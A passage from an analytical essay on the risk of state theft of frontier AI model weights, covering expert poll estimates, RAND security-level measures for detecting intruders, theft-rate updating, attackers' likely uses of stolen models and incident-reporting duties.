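A company can't buy SL5 at the last minute, either. In Dean's first poll, 15 of 27 people disagreed that reaching it would take less than six months, even if the government made AI security its top defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may eventually need the highest levels of protection to start planning the slow parts now, such as buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. This advice is sensible in the central and high cases. In the low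 case a company could delay construction, but it would be betting that the rate stays low for as long as construction takes.

Detection deserves money in all three cases. Dean's group of ten gave a 47% chance that the US government would learn within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027. Applied to the central case, this means a 28% chance over five years that a thief gets one company's weights and the government still doesn't know a month later. RAND's benchmarks include several measures that would help:

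- monitoring copies of the weights across the company's network, from SL2
- frequent searches for signs of an intruder, and decoys (known as honeypots) that no legitimate user has reason to touch, from SL3
- logs that the hardware protects from tampering, from SL4

Better detection would also improve the estimate. If one theft in five becomes public, 12 company-years with no publicly known theft give an upper bound of 1.25 thefts per company-year. If companies noticed and reported nine in ten, the bound would fall to 0.28, which would rule out the high case.

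Preparing for a theft includes working out what the thief would do with the model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* expects China to use stolen models for military purposes, to hack American infrastructure and to speed up its own AI research. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that the weights alone would reveal many research insights. He also thinks a thief could rarely make money by selling public access to the model, since the original developer could undercut the price. The two views on research are compatible, because a thief may learn little from studying the weights but still gain a lot by using the model for experiments or training data.

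A company in the central or high range should therefore test, before any theft, what its model can do with the safeguards removed. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the company can use it to find and report flaws in important systems before a thief can use a stolen copy to find them. The company should also know whom it has to tell about a theft, because California and the EU now have incident-reporting rules for frontier developers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises these rules for the companies' staff. The California law applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations.

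Other developers need to hear about a theft as well. In the earlier example, where the rate for every company is either 0.02 or 0.28, a theft at one company within a year would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50% to more than 90%. Each of the other companies' chance of a theft over the next five years would then rise from 42% to about 70%, but they would still be planning for 42% if the first company kept its theft secret.
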